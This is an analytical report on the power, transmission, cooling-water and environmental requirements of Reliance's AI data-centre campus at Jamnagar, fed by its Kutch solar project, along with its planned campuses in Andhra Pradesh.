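The Kutch site covers 550,000 acres, or about 2,230 square kilometres. Outlook Business' *Reliance to Begin Solar Power Generation from Kutch Project in H1 FY27* describes it as nearly three times the size of Singapore. Anant Ambani said in June that the finished project would generate more than 40 billion units a year. A unit is a kilowatt-hour, so 40 billion units a year is 40 terawatt-hours (TWh), an average output of about 4.6 GW.

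Solar panels in India average about a fifth of their full-sun output over a year. Generating 40 TWh a year would therefore take about 23 gigawatts-peak (GWp) of panels, measured by their output in full sun. At a typical five acres per megawatt, the panels would occupy only about a fifth of the site, so land will not limit the data centres.

Reliance has at times described a much larger project. In 2025 it aimed for up to 150 billion units a year, according to Mercom India's *Reliance Commissions First Line of GW-Scale Solar Module Manufacturing Facility*. In May 2026 The Pioneer's *First Reliance solar modules roll out from Gujarat* reported that Kutch could meet nearly 10% of India's electricity demand over the next decade. Those two figures agree, since India needs about 1,700 billion units a year. The June figure, which Anant Ambani put at about 3% of India's requirement, is barely a quarter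 as large. It may be for a first stage, although Ambani said it was the output once the hub was "fully operationalised".

Even the smaller project would generate far more electricity than the campus needs in the near term. Meta's building would use less than 5% of the project's annual output of 40 TWh, and a campus with a gigawatt of IT load would use about 28% at a PUE of 1.3.

Reliance also intends Kutch to supply users other than the data centres. In October 2025 it told investors that the project would serve the company's "captive requirements" and the production of green fuels, and it has since agreed to supply South Korea's Samsung C&T with ammonia made using renewable power, starting in the second half of FY29. The refinery complex could also use nearly a third of the planned output, since its load of about 1,450 MW, if constant, comes to 12.7 TWh a year. If Kutch grows slowly, Reliance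 will have to choose which of these uses to supply first.

### Panels and batteries for each stage

The calculation for Meta's building starts with a steady load of 168 MW:

168 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 1.47 TWh a year

168 MW ÷ 0.25 ≈ 670 MW of solar

168 MW × 16 hours ≈ 2.7 GWh of storage

The 0.25 is the capacity factor, the farm's average output as a share of the most it can send to the grid. Developers usually install more panels than that maximum requires, so 25% is reasonable here even though the panels average about 20% of their peak rating. Meta's building needs about 840 MWp of panels. The last line is based on eight hours of useful sun a day and a battery that supplies the whole load for the other sixteen.

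| Steady load | Electricity per year | Solar farm at a 25% capacity factor | Storage for 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MW | 0.39 TWh | 176 MW | 0.7 GWh |
| 120 MW | 1.05 TWh | 480 MW | 1.9 GWh |
| 168 MW | 1.47 TWh | 672 MW | 2.7 GWh |
| 1 GW | 8.76 TWh | 4,000 MW | 16 GWh |

If the loads in the first column are IT loads and the PUE is 1.3, everything in the table rises by 30%. Meta's building would then need 1.9 TWh a year, 870 MW of solar and 3.5 GWh of storage.

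Battery losses would increase the required size of the solar farm from 670 MW to about 720 MW. Batteries return about 90% of the energy that goes into them, and two-thirds of the building's electricity would pass through them.

Bad weather is a bigger problem. Suppose output fell by half for three cloudy days in the monsoon. The original farm would fall short by about 2 GWh a day, or 6 GWh in total, more than twice what the night-time battery holds. Reliance could buy more batteries for this, but they would sit idle for most of the year. Extra panels, wind power or a grid connection would probably cost less. Supplying 90% of the halls' electricity from Kutch is therefore much easier than supplying all of it every hour of the year.

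Anant Ambani's target is for Reliance to install 55 MWp of panels and 150 MWh of batteries a day when installation peaks. On average, 55 MWp of panels generate 11 MW, and 150 MWh of batteries could sustain that output for nearly 14 hours. This is close to a full night, so Reliance seems to be planning for round-the-clock power. A project meant mainly to sell daytime electricity would need far fewer batteries.

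At those rates, crews could install the panels for Meta's 168 MW in about 15 days and the batteries in 18. A full gigawatt would take three to four months. Installing 55 MWp a day comes to 20 GWp a year, the same as the annual output Reliance plans for its panel factory. The installation target therefore assumes that the factory runs at full capacity and that all its panels go to Kutch.

### The transmission route

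An overhead line from Kutch to Jamnagar has to go around the eastern end of the Gulf of Kutch. Reliance is building what it calls a dedicated corridor. In June, Anant Ambani said the company had awarded the engineering and construction contracts, but he gave no route, voltage or capacity.

The capacity the line needs depends on where Reliance puts the batteries. If they are beside the panels, as Ambani's description of an integrated hub suggests, the line for Meta's building can carry a steady 168 MW. If they are at Jamnagar, the line has to deliver the whole day's energy in about eight hours, or roughly 500 MW on average. Storage in Kutch makes the line cheaper and keeps it in use all night, but batteries there cannot supply the data halls if the line fails.

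The public grid offers a second route. The Central Electricity Regulatory Commission (CERC), which regulates transmission between Indian states, sets out the plan in its *Order in Petition No. 424/TL/2024* (2025). A new substation at Jamnagar, designed for about 3.6 GW of demand, will have a 765-kilovolt double-circuit line from Halvad, near the head of the gulf. Engineers will also divert two existing 400-kilovolt lines through the substation, one from Lakadia and one from a power station at Mundra, both in Kutch.

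Reliance bid to build this project but lost the auction to Adani, Google's partner at Visakhapatnam. Adani asked for ₹392 crore a year, against Reliance's final offer of ₹453 crore. The project's deadline was 14 October 2026. If Reliance uses the new substation for its campus, it will depend partly on a competitor's equipment, although Indian transmission companies must carry power for anyone with the right to use the network.

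Reliance had applied to draw 850 MW there from September 2027 and another 900 MW from March 2028. The combined 1,750 MW is enough for a gigawatt of IT load at a PUE of 1.3, with 450 MW left over. The national transmission planner warned that the start dates depended on further grid work, which it expected by September 2027.

These applications are the best outside evidence that Reliance expects very large new demand at Jamnagar, but they do not prove that computers will create it. Bidding for the substation began in January 2024, seven months before Mukesh Ambani announced the campus. Planners probably intended the substation to serve hydrogen plants. They assumed that plants making hydrogen and ammonia from renewable power would need 9.25 GW in Gujarat by 2031, according to Power Peak Digest's *NCT backs transmission schemes for 25.5 GW renewable evacuation in Gujarat* (2026). By December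 2025 they had received only one application for such plants, from the engineering company L&T for 0.575 GW at Kandla.

Either the planners did not class Reliance's 1,750 MW as hydrogen demand, or Reliance had dropped its applications. In both cases, the shortage of hydrogen projects could help the data centres, because a substation sized for hydrogen plants that are delayed or never built would have room for other customers.

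### Progress by 30 October 2026

On Reliance Industries' results call of 30 October, a J.P. Morgan analyst asked whether the company had started installing panels in Kutch after the monsoon, as it had planned. Karan Suri, who speaks for the new-energy business, replied that installation was "still on track" and added, "I will not say that the first module has gone" (*Webcast & Transcript For the Quarterly Results*, 2026).

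Kutch apparently had few or no panels in place. Suri said development work had sped up. He expected the transmission connection in the first quarter of 2027, with the necessary panels installed by then. He also expected revenue from the new-energy business in FY28, which begins in April 2027.

| Part of the chain | Earlier forecast | Position on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel factory | 20 GW a year, no date | Above 6 GW a year; 20 GW expected in early 2027 |
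| Solar-cell factory | 20 GW a year, no date | Near 5 GW a year; 20 GW expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Battery packs and containers | Second half of 2026 | Expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Battery cells | No separate date | Expected in the second half of 2027 |
| First solar power from Kutch | April to September 2026 | No panel confirmed; connection expected in the first quarter of 2027 |

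The forecast in the last row dates from October 2025, when Reliance told investors that it would start commissioning solar generation in the first half of the following year. Outlook Business took this to mean the first half of the financial year FY27, which ended on 30 September 2026 without any reported generation. If the connection comes by the end of March 2027, the project will be about six months late. That is a small delay for work on this scale, but as recently as July Suri promised power before the end of 2026, so half of the delay became known in a single quarter.

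Panel supply seems to be the smallest of Reliance's difficulties. By June it had made nearly 1 GW of panels, more than the 840 MWp that Meta's 168 MW requires. The factory has a capacity of 6 GW a year, so at full output it could make another 840 MWp in about seven weeks, but Reliance has not reported production anywhere near that rate. The manufacturing steps before the cell are less advanced. Suri said only that work on ingots, wafers, polysilicon and glass was progressing well.

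Battery production is further behind. In its annual report for FY26, Reliance expected to increase production at its 40 GWh battery factory in the second half of 2026, according to Energetica India's *Reliance Operationalises Clean Energy Giga Complex*. Anant Ambani said in June that all the equipment for the first phase was on site, and announced an eventual expansion to 120 GWh a year. A grid battery is a container of packs, and each pack holds many cells, which store the energy. By October, Suri expected to assemble packs and containers in the first half of 2027 and to start making cells between June and December.

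Until it makes its own cells, Reliance can assemble battery packs from imported ones. Any battery that reaches Kutch before late 2027 will probably contain Chinese cells, because China dominates production of the lithium iron phosphate type that Reliance has chosen. Imported cells would store solar power just as well, but they would delay the self-sufficiency that Mukesh Ambani presents as the purpose of the whole programme.

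Once the factory works, it should easily supply the campus. At 40 GWh a year, it would produce 2.7 GWh of storage in less than four weeks and enough storage for a gigawatt in about five months.

### Power for the first halls

Reliance expects to finish its 44 MW stage between the end of February and the end of April 2027, about when the Kutch project is due to be connected. Even if neither is delayed again, the data halls will need another source of power at night until the batteries are ready. Solar panels without storage would cover about a third of a constant load. Meta's building, due in June 2028, is more likely to open with both panels and batteries ready.

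The national grid is the obvious interim supply. Mercom India's *Transmission Line to Supply 500 MW of Renewable Energy to Reliance Refinery* reports that Reliance, when it applied for a grid connection, said the refinery had run without any outside connection for 20 years. State-controlled Power Grid has since built a 400-kilovolt line to the complex from a substation at Jam Khambhaliya. Engineers energised the line in April 2024 to deter cable theft, and the National Power Portal (2025) lists it as completed in January 2025.

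Reliance obtained the right to draw 500 MW through this connection from October 2024 and another 300 MW from March 2026, according to CERC's *Order in Petition 161/MP/2024* (2025). A 44 MW hall with a PUE of 1.3 would need 57 MW, or 7% of the combined 800 MW. The 120 MW stage and Meta's building together would need about 374 MW, less than half of that total.

Reliance told CERC that it had surplus grid access and asked to share it with other companies in the group. The national transmission company objected that the rules did not allow this. The case concerned a solar-manufacturing subsidiary and several other plants, but a similar question could arise at the campus, because Reliance Industries holds the grid access while a subsidiary, Reliance Intelligence, owns the data halls.

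The refinery's own power plants could also supply some electricity to the campus. T&D India, a trade publication, gives their capacity as 1,750 MW and the refinery's load as 1,450 MW. The 300 MW difference would cover Meta's building and its cooling, but Reliance needs to keep some of it in reserve for when a turbine breaks down or needs maintenance.

### The refinery's fuel and emissions

Much of the refinery's power comes from gasified petcoke, which is currently cheap. On the October call Srinivas Tuttagunta, who presented the refining results, said gas had cost a little over $20 in the previous quarter, compared with the high single digits for coke. These prices were apparently per million British thermal units, the usual measure for gas. He said the difference had raised refining profits.

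Even with cheap fuel, the electricity would be expensive. At $8 per million British thermal units and 45% efficiency, the fuel for each kilowatt-hour costs about 6 cents, or nearly ₹6, excluding the cost of the plant. That is more than the ₹5 assumed earlier for the data centres' entire electricity price. If the gasifiers have no spare capacity and Reliance has to burn imported gas at $20 to power the data halls, the fuel alone would cost about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

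Petcoke is also one of the dirtiest fuels in use. It is almost entirely carbon, and gasifying it loses some of its energy before the gas reaches a turbine. A rough estimate from its carbon content puts emissions at 1 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 0.7 kg for the average Indian grid supply. Reliance removes some carbon dioxide from the gas before burning it, but this reduces total emissions only if the company stores what it removes.

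At full load, Meta's building would cause about 1.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year on petcoke power, or 1.3 million tonnes on average grid power. The 44 MW hall would cause about 29,000 tonnes for each month it ran on grid power. Reliance aims to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2035, so using refinery power for a year or two would not by itself break that target, but it would contradict the claim that the halls run entirely on clean energy.

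Reliance can avoid the contradiction, at least in its accounts, by buying renewable electricity from other producers, and it obtained the grid connection for that purpose. Jam Khambhaliya collects electricity from solar and wind farms in Gujarat, and the link lets the refinery meet its renewable purchase obligation, as Sharma reported in *PGCIL commissions project that’ll allow Reliance’s Jamnagar oil refinery to meet its RPO*. The obligation legally requires large users to get part of their electricity from renewable sources.

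The first halls will probably run on grid electricity, with purchased wind and solar power to match some or all of it. Wind would be especially useful because it blows at night and strengthens during the monsoon, when solar output falls. Reliance would have to keep separate accounts, however, because it cannot count the same megawatt-hour towards both the refinery's obligation and a computer hall's green power.

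The refinery's power plants may be more valuable as a backup. Data centres normally rely on diesel generators during a long power cut, and a site drawing 218 MW would need nearly 90 generators of 2.5 MW each. Jamnagar has two large sources that can work independently, the national grid and the refinery's plants. If Reliance connects the halls to both, it may need fewer diesel generators, though a tenant as cautious as Meta might insist on them anyway. Neither company has described the backup arrangements.

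### Meta's wind and solar contracts

On the day it announced the lease, Meta also announced contracts for 925 MW of new solar and wind power in India, none of it in Gujarat. CleanMax will provide 837 MW in Rajasthan and Karnataka. Fourth Partner Energy will provide 88 MW across Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh.

Meta describes these contracts as separate from the Jamnagar supply, which Reliance is responsible for. They are part of Meta's global goal of matching its operations with 100% clean and renewable energy. Matching means buying as much renewable electricity as one consumes, wherever the plants are. A wind farm in Karnataka feeds the grid there, while the building in Gujarat uses whatever electricity its own connection delivers. A certificate for each megawatt-hour gives the buyer the sole right to claim the renewable generation.

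At an average capacity factor of 25% to 35%, the 925 MW would generate 2.0 to 2.8 TWh a year, more than Meta's building would use at full load, even with a PUE of 1.3. If Kutch were late, Meta could perhaps use the contracts to cover Jamnagar on paper. That would leave less for their other purpose, offsetting emissions from suppliers and other business partners in Meta's Indian value chain.

The contracts may still reduce emissions more quickly than Kutch does. Wind and solar developers can borrow more easily when a company like Meta has promised to buy their output for many years, and Meta says the projects are new. Meta's money made much less difference if CleanMax would have built them anyway for another customer, but outsiders can seldom tell whether that is the case.

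### Annual and hourly matching

Companies usually match their electricity use with renewable generation over a year. Under that method, Meta could claim that its building was fully renewable with 672 MW of solar and no batteries. On an average day the farm would generate about 4,030 MWh, the same amount the building uses. The building would use 1,340 MWh of this directly while the sun shone. The other 2,690 MWh would go to the grid, and at night the building would draw the same amount from the grid, mostly generated by coal plants.

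Hourly matching allows a company to count renewable electricity only against what it consumes in the same hour. The same building would score about 33%. To reach 100%, it would need the 2.7 GWh of storage, or wind and other sources that generate at night. Google aims to run on carbon-free energy every hour by 2030 on the grids where it operates. In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose accounting rules most large companies use, proposed hourly matching as the future standard for claims about purchased electricity.

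Supporters of annual matching argue that saving a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate at any time of day. If the midday surplus lets a coal plant burn less, that saving offsets the coal burned at night. A company can then buy the cheapest renewable power in the region with the dirtiest electricity, and cut more emissions per rupee than it would by buying batteries. This is a serious argument in India, where coal generates most of the electricity.

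Whether the building's daytime surplus offsets the coal power it uses at night depends on what the surplus displaces. As India adds solar farms, their output increasingly arrives when the grid already has plenty of power. Operators have at times told solar farms in Rajasthan, where some of Meta's new capacity will be, to reduce output because the lines could not carry it all. If a quarter of the building's surplus only displaced other solar power, about 670 MWh of coal power a night would not be offset. That coal power would emit roughly 220,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, although the annual account would still show 100% renewable electricity.

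Hourly matching also has weaknesses. A company could meet the test by buying power from old hydroelectric dams that would have run anyway, leaving other customers with more coal power. Matching the last few per cent of demand is also very expensive, for the reason shown in the monsoon example, and requiring a complete match might lead some companies to do nothing.

The cost of running the computers at Jamnagar on stored solar power for most nights of the year looks manageable. If batteries cost $100 per kilowatt-hour installed, 2.7 GWh would cost $270 million, or between 4% and 8% of the estimated cost of Meta's chips and servers. The case for annual matching is therefore weaker here than for a business with thin margins, such as a textile mill.

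Reliance has effectively promised more than annual matching for its own data halls. Akash Ambani said that Kutch would power them entirely, and his brother described round-the-clock supply from solar panels and batteries. Neither said whether Reliance would match supply to use hourly or annually. Meta's goal is matching, which companies normally do annually.

Once the halls are running, meters at both ends of the line will record the flow throughout the day, which would make the difference easy to determine. If Reliance publishes hourly figures for Kutch's output, the batteries and the halls' consumption, anyone can work out how much of the computing ran on solar power. A single annual total could look the same whether the campus ran on coal or batteries at night.

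## Cooling with desalinated seawater

Nearly all the electricity used by the computers at Jamnagar will leave them as heat. A chip computes by moving electric charge through billions of tiny switches, and resistance along the way turns the energy into heat. Only a negligible share leaves as light through optical fibres. If Meta's 168 MW is IT load, the computers will give off 168 MW of heat at full load, as much as 84,000 two-kilowatt room heaters.

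In June, Meta and Reliance Industries both said the building would be "cooled with desalinated seawater". In their announcements, they did not specify the cooling design, the volume of water or the desalination plant. Depending on the design, the building could use several million litres of water a day or almost none.

### From the chip to the open air

Air cannot easily cool the newest AI racks, because a rack drawing 140 kilowatts puts out too much heat in too small a space. Engineers instead press a metal plate with fine channels against each chip and pump liquid through it. If the liquid is water and warms by 10°C, a 140-kilowatt rack needs about 3.3 litres a second. Fans still cool some of the smaller components.

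The warm liquid then flows to a heat exchanger, where thin metal plates separate it from a second circuit that serves the whole building. Heat crosses the plates but the liquids do not mix, so the water near the chips stays clean. The inner loop, which cools the chips, is closed in almost every design.

The second circuit has to release the heat outdoors. In a cooling tower, some of the water evaporates and carries heat away, so the operator has to add more water. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing air over sealed pipes, and loses almost no water. But it can only cool the water to a few degrees above the air temperature, while a tower can cool it below the air temperature unless the air is very humid.

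Summer afternoons in Gujarat can approach 40°C, when a dry cooler might supply water at 45°C. Water that warm can cool some recent AI servers, but others would need chillers, which work like large refrigerators and use much more electricity than a dry cooler's fans.

### How much water Meta's building could use

The calculation assumes cooling towers that run all year, with the computers always at full load:

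168 MW × 24 hours ≈ 4,030 MWh a day

4,030 MWh × 1.8 litres per kWh ≈ 7.3 million litres a day

The 1.8 litres is a commonly quoted average for data centres, and the physics of evaporation gives about the same figure. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kWh, so each kilowatt-hour of heat evaporates about 1.5 litres. At a PUE of 1.2, the site produces 1.2 kWh of heat for every kilowatt-hour the computers use, which evaporates about 1.8 litres.

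The towers would need somewhat more water than they evaporate, because evaporation leaves dissolved salts behind and the operator has to drain some of the water before the salts build up. Desalinated water contains little salt, which should keep this loss to about a tenth. But if 168 MW is the power for the whole site, the computers would use less electricity and the towers would evaporate about 6 million litres.

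At the Indian planning norm of 135 litres per person per day, 7.3 million litres would supply about 54,000 people. That would be a serious demand on a dry district's rivers or wells, but it is small for a desalination plant that serves a refinery.

### Reverse osmosis and its energy cost

Most new desalination plants use reverse osmosis. Pumps force seawater against a membrane that lets water through but holds back nearly all the salt. Water would naturally flow the other way, from the fresh side to the salty side, and overcoming this takes a pressure of around 60 bar, about 60 times atmospheric pressure. Fresh water comes out on one side of the membrane and concentrated brine on the other.

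Raising a cubic metre of water to 60 bar takes about 1.7 kWh. If 40% of the seawater becomes fresh water, the plant has to pressurise 2.5 cubic metres to produce one, which would take 4.2 kWh even with perfect pumps. Most of that energy leaves with the brine, which is still under pressure. A pressure exchanger transfers this pressure to incoming seawater, so the main pumps supply only a little over 2 kWh per cubic metre of fresh water. Intake pumps, filters and other equipment add about 1 kWh. A total of 3.5 kWh per cubic metre is therefore reasonable for a modern plant.

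7,260 m³ × 3.5 kWh ≈ 25 MWh a day

25 MWh ÷ 4,030 MWh ≈ 0.6%

Desalination would draw about 1 MW on average. Even at a total cost of $1 per cubic metre, a year's supply of desalinated water would cost Meta, which pays for the water, about $2.6 million, compared with about $100 million for electricity.

The result changes if Reliance uses dry coolers. The table assumes that the dry design's average PUE is 0.05 higher than the tower design's, because of its fans and occasional use of chillers. The difference could be much smaller if the servers accept very warm water.

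| Cooling outdoors | Water evaporated per day | Electricity to desalinate it | Extra cooling electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers all year | 7,260 m³ | 25 MWh | None |
| Dry coolers, with evaporation for a fifth of the year | 1,450 m³ on average | 5 MWh | Up to 160 MWh |
| Dry coolers only | Almost none | Almost none | 200 MWh |

A closed outer circuit would need water mainly for its first fill. If the circuit held 2,000 cubic metres, filling it would take less water than the towers would evaporate in seven hours.

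On these assumptions, the dry design saves 25 MWh a day on desalination but uses an extra 200 MWh a day for cooling. At ₹5 per kilowatt-hour, the additional power would cost about $3.9 million a year, somewhat more than the desalinated water. The scarcity of fresh water, the usual argument for dry cooling, is a weaker reason on a coast with a large desalination plant, where evaporative cooling may be cheaper and use less energy.

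The wording of the June announcements weakly suggests evaporative cooling. Reliance Industries listed "water availability" among the site's advantages, which would hardly matter for a circuit that needed filling only once. But a sealed system filled with desalinated water would also fit the companies' description.

According to The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre*, the two data-centre parks in Google's project at Visakhapatnam will need around 500 cubic metres of water a day between them. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, that would cool only about 12 MW of computers by evaporation, although Google first announced the project as 1 GW. Either the developers intend to use mostly dry cooling or the water figure covers only a small first stage. A daily water figure for Jamnagar would probably show which cooling design Reliance has chosen.

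### The refinery's desalination plants

Reliance has desalinated seawater at Jamnagar since 1998. Its older plants boil seawater in a series of chambers at falling pressure, using the steam from each chamber to heat the next. *Gujarat Reliance Desalination Plant (India)*, a page from IDE Technologies, the Israeli company that built them, gives a capacity of 134,400 cubic metres a day for these thermal units, which were commissioned between 1998 and 2015. In 2016, IDE delivered Reliance's first seawater reverse-osmosis plant there, which uses membranes instead of heat.

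Published figures for the plant's capacity differ somewhat. Oil & Gas Journal's *Reliance expands desalination plant at Jamnagar refinery* (2014) gave the existing capacity as 160,000 cubic metres a day. Energy Recovery, the American maker of the plant's pressure exchangers, said its equipment would add 188,000, and IDE expected an eventual total of 400,000. Nguyen (2017), of the engineering company Bechtel, wrote that the refinery was getting about 168,000 cubic metres a day from reverse osmosis.

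The complex can produce about 300,000 cubic metres of fresh water a day if the thermal units that IDE lists are still running beside that reverse-osmosis plant. It can produce up to 400,000 if Reliance completed the whole expansion, and much less if it has retired the thermal units.

| Steady IT load | Water for cooling towers, per day | Share of 300,000 m³ |
|---|---|---|
| 44 MW | 1,900 m³ | 0.6% |
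| 120 MW | 5,200 m³ | 1.7% |
| 168 MW | 7,260 m³ | 2.4% |
| 1 GW | 43,200 m³ | 14% |

Meta's building would use a small share of the water from plants of this size, but a full gigawatt of data-centre capacity would use a large share and might require a new plant.

It is harder to judge whether the existing plants have water to spare. Nguyen reported that the refinery had enough surplus to water a 1,600-acre belt of trees and Asia's largest mango farm, but that was in 2017. Reliance Industries says that its hydrocarbon businesses withdrew 228.5 million cubic metres of water in FY26, of which 47%, or about 294,000 cubic metres a day, was seawater or desalinated water. Supplying all of that would take nearly all of the Jamnagar desalination plants' capacity if it is 300,000 cubic metres a day, but would leave about a quarter unused if it is 400,000. However, the figure also covers Reliance's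 other sites, and some of the seawater may not have been desalinated.

Reliance and Meta did not say in June whether the data centre would use the refinery's desalination plants. Sharing them would save money, at least for the first buildings, because the seawater intake, outfall and staff are already there. A separate plant would protect Meta from a shortage if the refinery needed more water.

The source also affects the energy calculation, because the 0.6% figure applies only to reverse osmosis. A thermal unit that makes ten tonnes of water with each tonne of steam uses about 64 kWh of heat per cubic metre. Supplying Meta's building would then take about 465 MWh of heat a day, equal to more than a tenth of the computers' electricity. Low-pressure steam is worth much less than electricity, but at Jamnagar it would come largely from burning fossil fuels, which would be hard to reconcile with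 the promise of renewable power.

### Fresh water in a dry district

The main benefit of desalination is that Meta's building does not have to compete with farms and towns for fresh water. The environment ministry already bars the refinery complex from pumping groundwater, even for its housing. The ministry's clearance for the 2005 expansion also required Reliance to desalinate all the water the complex needs. Reliance says in its *Half Yearly Compliance Report* (2024) that it complies with both conditions.

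The same report says the complex receives water, with a state water company's approval, from the Narmada, a river whose canals supply much of Gujarat. The report does not explain how this is consistent with meeting "the total water demand" by desalination. Reliance may treat the river water as a reserve, or use it for purposes the condition does not cover.

The complex could send desalinated water to Meta and replace it with river water at the refinery. Meta could then truthfully say that it cooled its computers with desalinated seawater, even though the complex as a whole took more water from the Narmada. Published annual figures for how much water the whole complex takes from each source would show whether this had happened.

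Stored rainwater is another reserve. Reliance reports that its storm-water ponds hold about 1.56 million cubic metres. When full, they could supply Meta's cooling towers for seven months if the company had no other use for the water. But Reliance already reuses this water, and the ponds depend on a short and unreliable monsoon.

### Brine and the Gulf of Kutch

Desalination moves the environmental impact from rivers and wells to the sea. The southern shore of the Gulf of Kutch has coral reefs and mangroves, many of them inside a marine national park and sanctuary. Reliance takes seawater from the gulf and returns brine to it.

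At a yield of 40%, producing 7,260 cubic metres of fresh water a day would require about 18,100 cubic metres of seawater and leave about 10,900 cubic metres of brine. The intake, about 210 litres a second, would also draw in plankton, fish eggs and larvae small enough to pass through the screens, and few would survive.

Direct seawater cooling would require a far larger flow, about 700,000 cubic metres a day to remove 168 MW of heat if the water warmed by 5°C. Cooling towers filled with seawater would require a flow between the two. Nayara Energy, which runs the neighbouring refinery at Vadinar, cools its power plant with seawater, and its clearance gives the return flow to the sea as 3,900 cubic metres an hour (Nayara Energy, 2026). Desalination uses energy, but it reduces seawater intake and protects the cooling equipment from salt.

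The brine from the Jamnagar complex is much saltier than the gulf. Between April and September 2024, one set of Reliance's tests found that the brine averaged about 59,100 milligrams of dissolved solids per litre, at 33–34°C. Ordinary seawater has about 35,000, and the gulf usually has somewhat more because it loses more water to evaporation than rivers bring in. Brine is also denser than seawater, so without good mixing it sinks and spreads along the seabed, where corals and other animals cannot move away.

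Reliance discharges the brine through a diffuser, a pipe with many openings that release it in fast jets. The jets pull in surrounding seawater, which dilutes the brine before it settles. If the gulf has 38,000 milligrams of salt per litre, diluting the brine about twentyfold would bring it within 1,000 milligrams per litre of that level. The gulf's strong tides help dilute it.

The National Institute of Oceanography (NIO), a government research institute, chose the discharge point with Reliance and modelled how the brine would disperse. According to Reliance Industries (2023), the gasification plant's brine and waste from the final stage of its effluent treatment also go through this diffuser. That may explain why the 2024 tests found about 10 milligrams of ammonia nitrogen per litre, far more than seawater normally contains. Excess nitrogen feeds algae, which can smother coral. The same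 tests found no detectable oil, phenols or heavy metals.

Brine from desalinating the data centre's water would add little nitrogen, since it would be mostly concentrated seawater. The cooling towers would discharge much less water than the desalination process, but that water could contain the chemicals operators use to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth.

The extra salt is also a local problem rather than a gulf-wide one, because the salt in the brine came from the gulf and the data centre would remove only water. Meta's cooling towers would use about as much water as evaporates from 1.5 square kilometres of sea at 5 millimetres a day. At the same yield, the 168,000 cubic metres a day of reverse-osmosis water that Nguyen reported would already leave about 250,000 cubic metres of brine, to which Meta's share would add about 4%.

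Most evidence about the condition of the sea near the outfall comes through Reliance. The company says that NIO regularly surveys the marine life and mangroves, and that water is tested on both sides of the diffuser. It has planted 875 acres of mangroves and sent the park authorities a plan for managing the corals. It says they recommended no action on the plan. Reliance marked nearly every condition in its 2024 report as "Complied", but the ministry's form carries a warning not to treat the document as a conclusion on compliance.

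The ministry also asked Reliance to look into making salt from the brine, which would have kept some of the brine out of the gulf. Reliance replied that it had explored the idea and found it not feasible.

A single data centre's share of the brine is small, so the combined effect of all the industry along the coast matters more. When the ministry approved an expansion of the refinery in 2000, it made Reliance promise to follow the recommendations of a state study of how much development the gulf could bear. In its *Environment Clearance Compliance & Monitoring Report* (2023), Reliance Industries said it had asked Gujarat's government for the study and learned that the government had no such report. Reliance gave the same answer in 2024. A gigawatt campus with cooling towers would add about 65,000 cubic metres of brine a day, and without the study regulators would have no agreed limit for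 the gulf to judge that addition against.

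## Reliance's AI data centres elsewhere in India

In November 2025 the government of Andhra Pradesh, on India's east coast, signed preliminary agreements for two 1 GW AI campuses in and around the city of Visakhapatnam. One was with Reliance alone, and the other was with Digital Connexion, Reliance's joint venture with the investor Brookfield and the data-centre company Digital Realty. A year later, the state was still trying to acquire land for Reliance's own campus from farmers who did not want to give it up.

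### The "twin" of Jamnagar

Reliance's agreement, signed on 14 November 2025, was a memorandum of understanding, which states both sides' intentions but seldom obliges either to build. Andhra Pradesh's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, said the data centre would operate as a "twin" to the one in Jamnagar, according to The Week's *RIL to set up 1 GW AI Data Centre* (2025). He did not say how much it would cost.

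A twin data centre on the opposite coast could take over some of Jamnagar's work if an earthquake or a broken cable shut down the Jamnagar site. The two sites would be less useful for training large models together because they are nearly 1,500 km apart. A signal needs at least 15 milliseconds for the round trip, and GPUs that train a model together exchange data far more often than once every 15 milliseconds.

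Reliance calls the design "fully modular". Builders of modular data centres repeat a standard block of computer racks, power equipment and cooling, and often assemble much of it in a factory while crews prepare the site. Reliance could adapt later blocks to newer chips. It wants the halls to accept Google's TPUs as well as GPUs, which would widen its choice of suppliers and tenants.

Reliance also promised 6 GWp of solar panels, which Naidu said would double the state's ground-mounted solar capacity. At a fifth of full-sun output, the same average as for Kutch, a steady gigawatt needs:

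1 GW ÷ 0.2 = 5 GWp

Battery losses raise the requirement to 5.4 GWp. The other 0.6 GWp is a reasonable allowance for power-line losses and the decline in panel output with age. But 6 GWp is enough only if 1 GW is the power for the whole site. If 1 GW is the IT load alone and the PUE is 1.3, Reliance would need about 7 GWp.

At five acres per megawatt, 6 GWp of panels would cover 30,000 acres, about 35 times the land the state has approved for the data centre, so the solar farm will have to be elsewhere in Andhra Pradesh. TimesTech's *Reliance Bets Big on Andhra Pradesh* reports that the state has waived its transmission charges for 20 years. Reliance would therefore apparently bring the power to the campus over the public grid, whereas in Gujarat it is building its own line.

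### Growth to 1.5 GW

By April 2026 the plan had grown by half, to 1.5 GW. A state committee approved the cluster, which would cost ₹1.6 lakh crore (just over $17 billion) including battery storage, according to Outlook Business' *After Google, Reliance Steps In*. The first phase is a 500 MW data centre at Polipalli, a village near the new Bhogapuram airport, which Reliance expects to open by October 2028. The second phase, at Bhogapuram East and West, would follow by 2030. Six gigawatts-peak of solar would supply only about three-quarters of the electricity needed for a constant 1.5 GW load.

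The state's formal order of 20 May 2026 lists a lower investment, ₹1.08 lakh crore (about $11.4 billion). A news-agency account of the order on TaxTMI describes the project as "giga-scale" but doesn't give its capacity in megawatts. At April's cost per gigawatt, the lower sum would pay for almost exactly 1 GW, so the order may cover only part of the plan. The order could also leave out the batteries.

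The state approved 855 of the 935 acres Reliance had requested. The 80-acre difference equals the size of the desalination plant Reliance wanted, and in its order the state told one of its agencies to study owning such a plant jointly with the company.

The order also sets limits on five of the subsidies:

| Incentive | Period | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of spending on machinery and equipment | Ten instalments | ₹4,500 crore |
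| ₹1 off each unit of electricity | 15 years | ₹3,114 crore |
| Refund of state sales tax on construction | 10 years, or until full capacity | ₹2,527 crore |
| Refund of state sales tax on leasing | 10 years | ₹1,800 crore |
| 15% off the water tariff | 10 years | ₹552 crore |
| Total | | ₹12,494 crore |

The total is about $1.3 billion, or nearly 12% of the investment in the order. Reliance would also get a quarter off the land price, along with the waived grid charges and exemptions from electricity and stamp duties.

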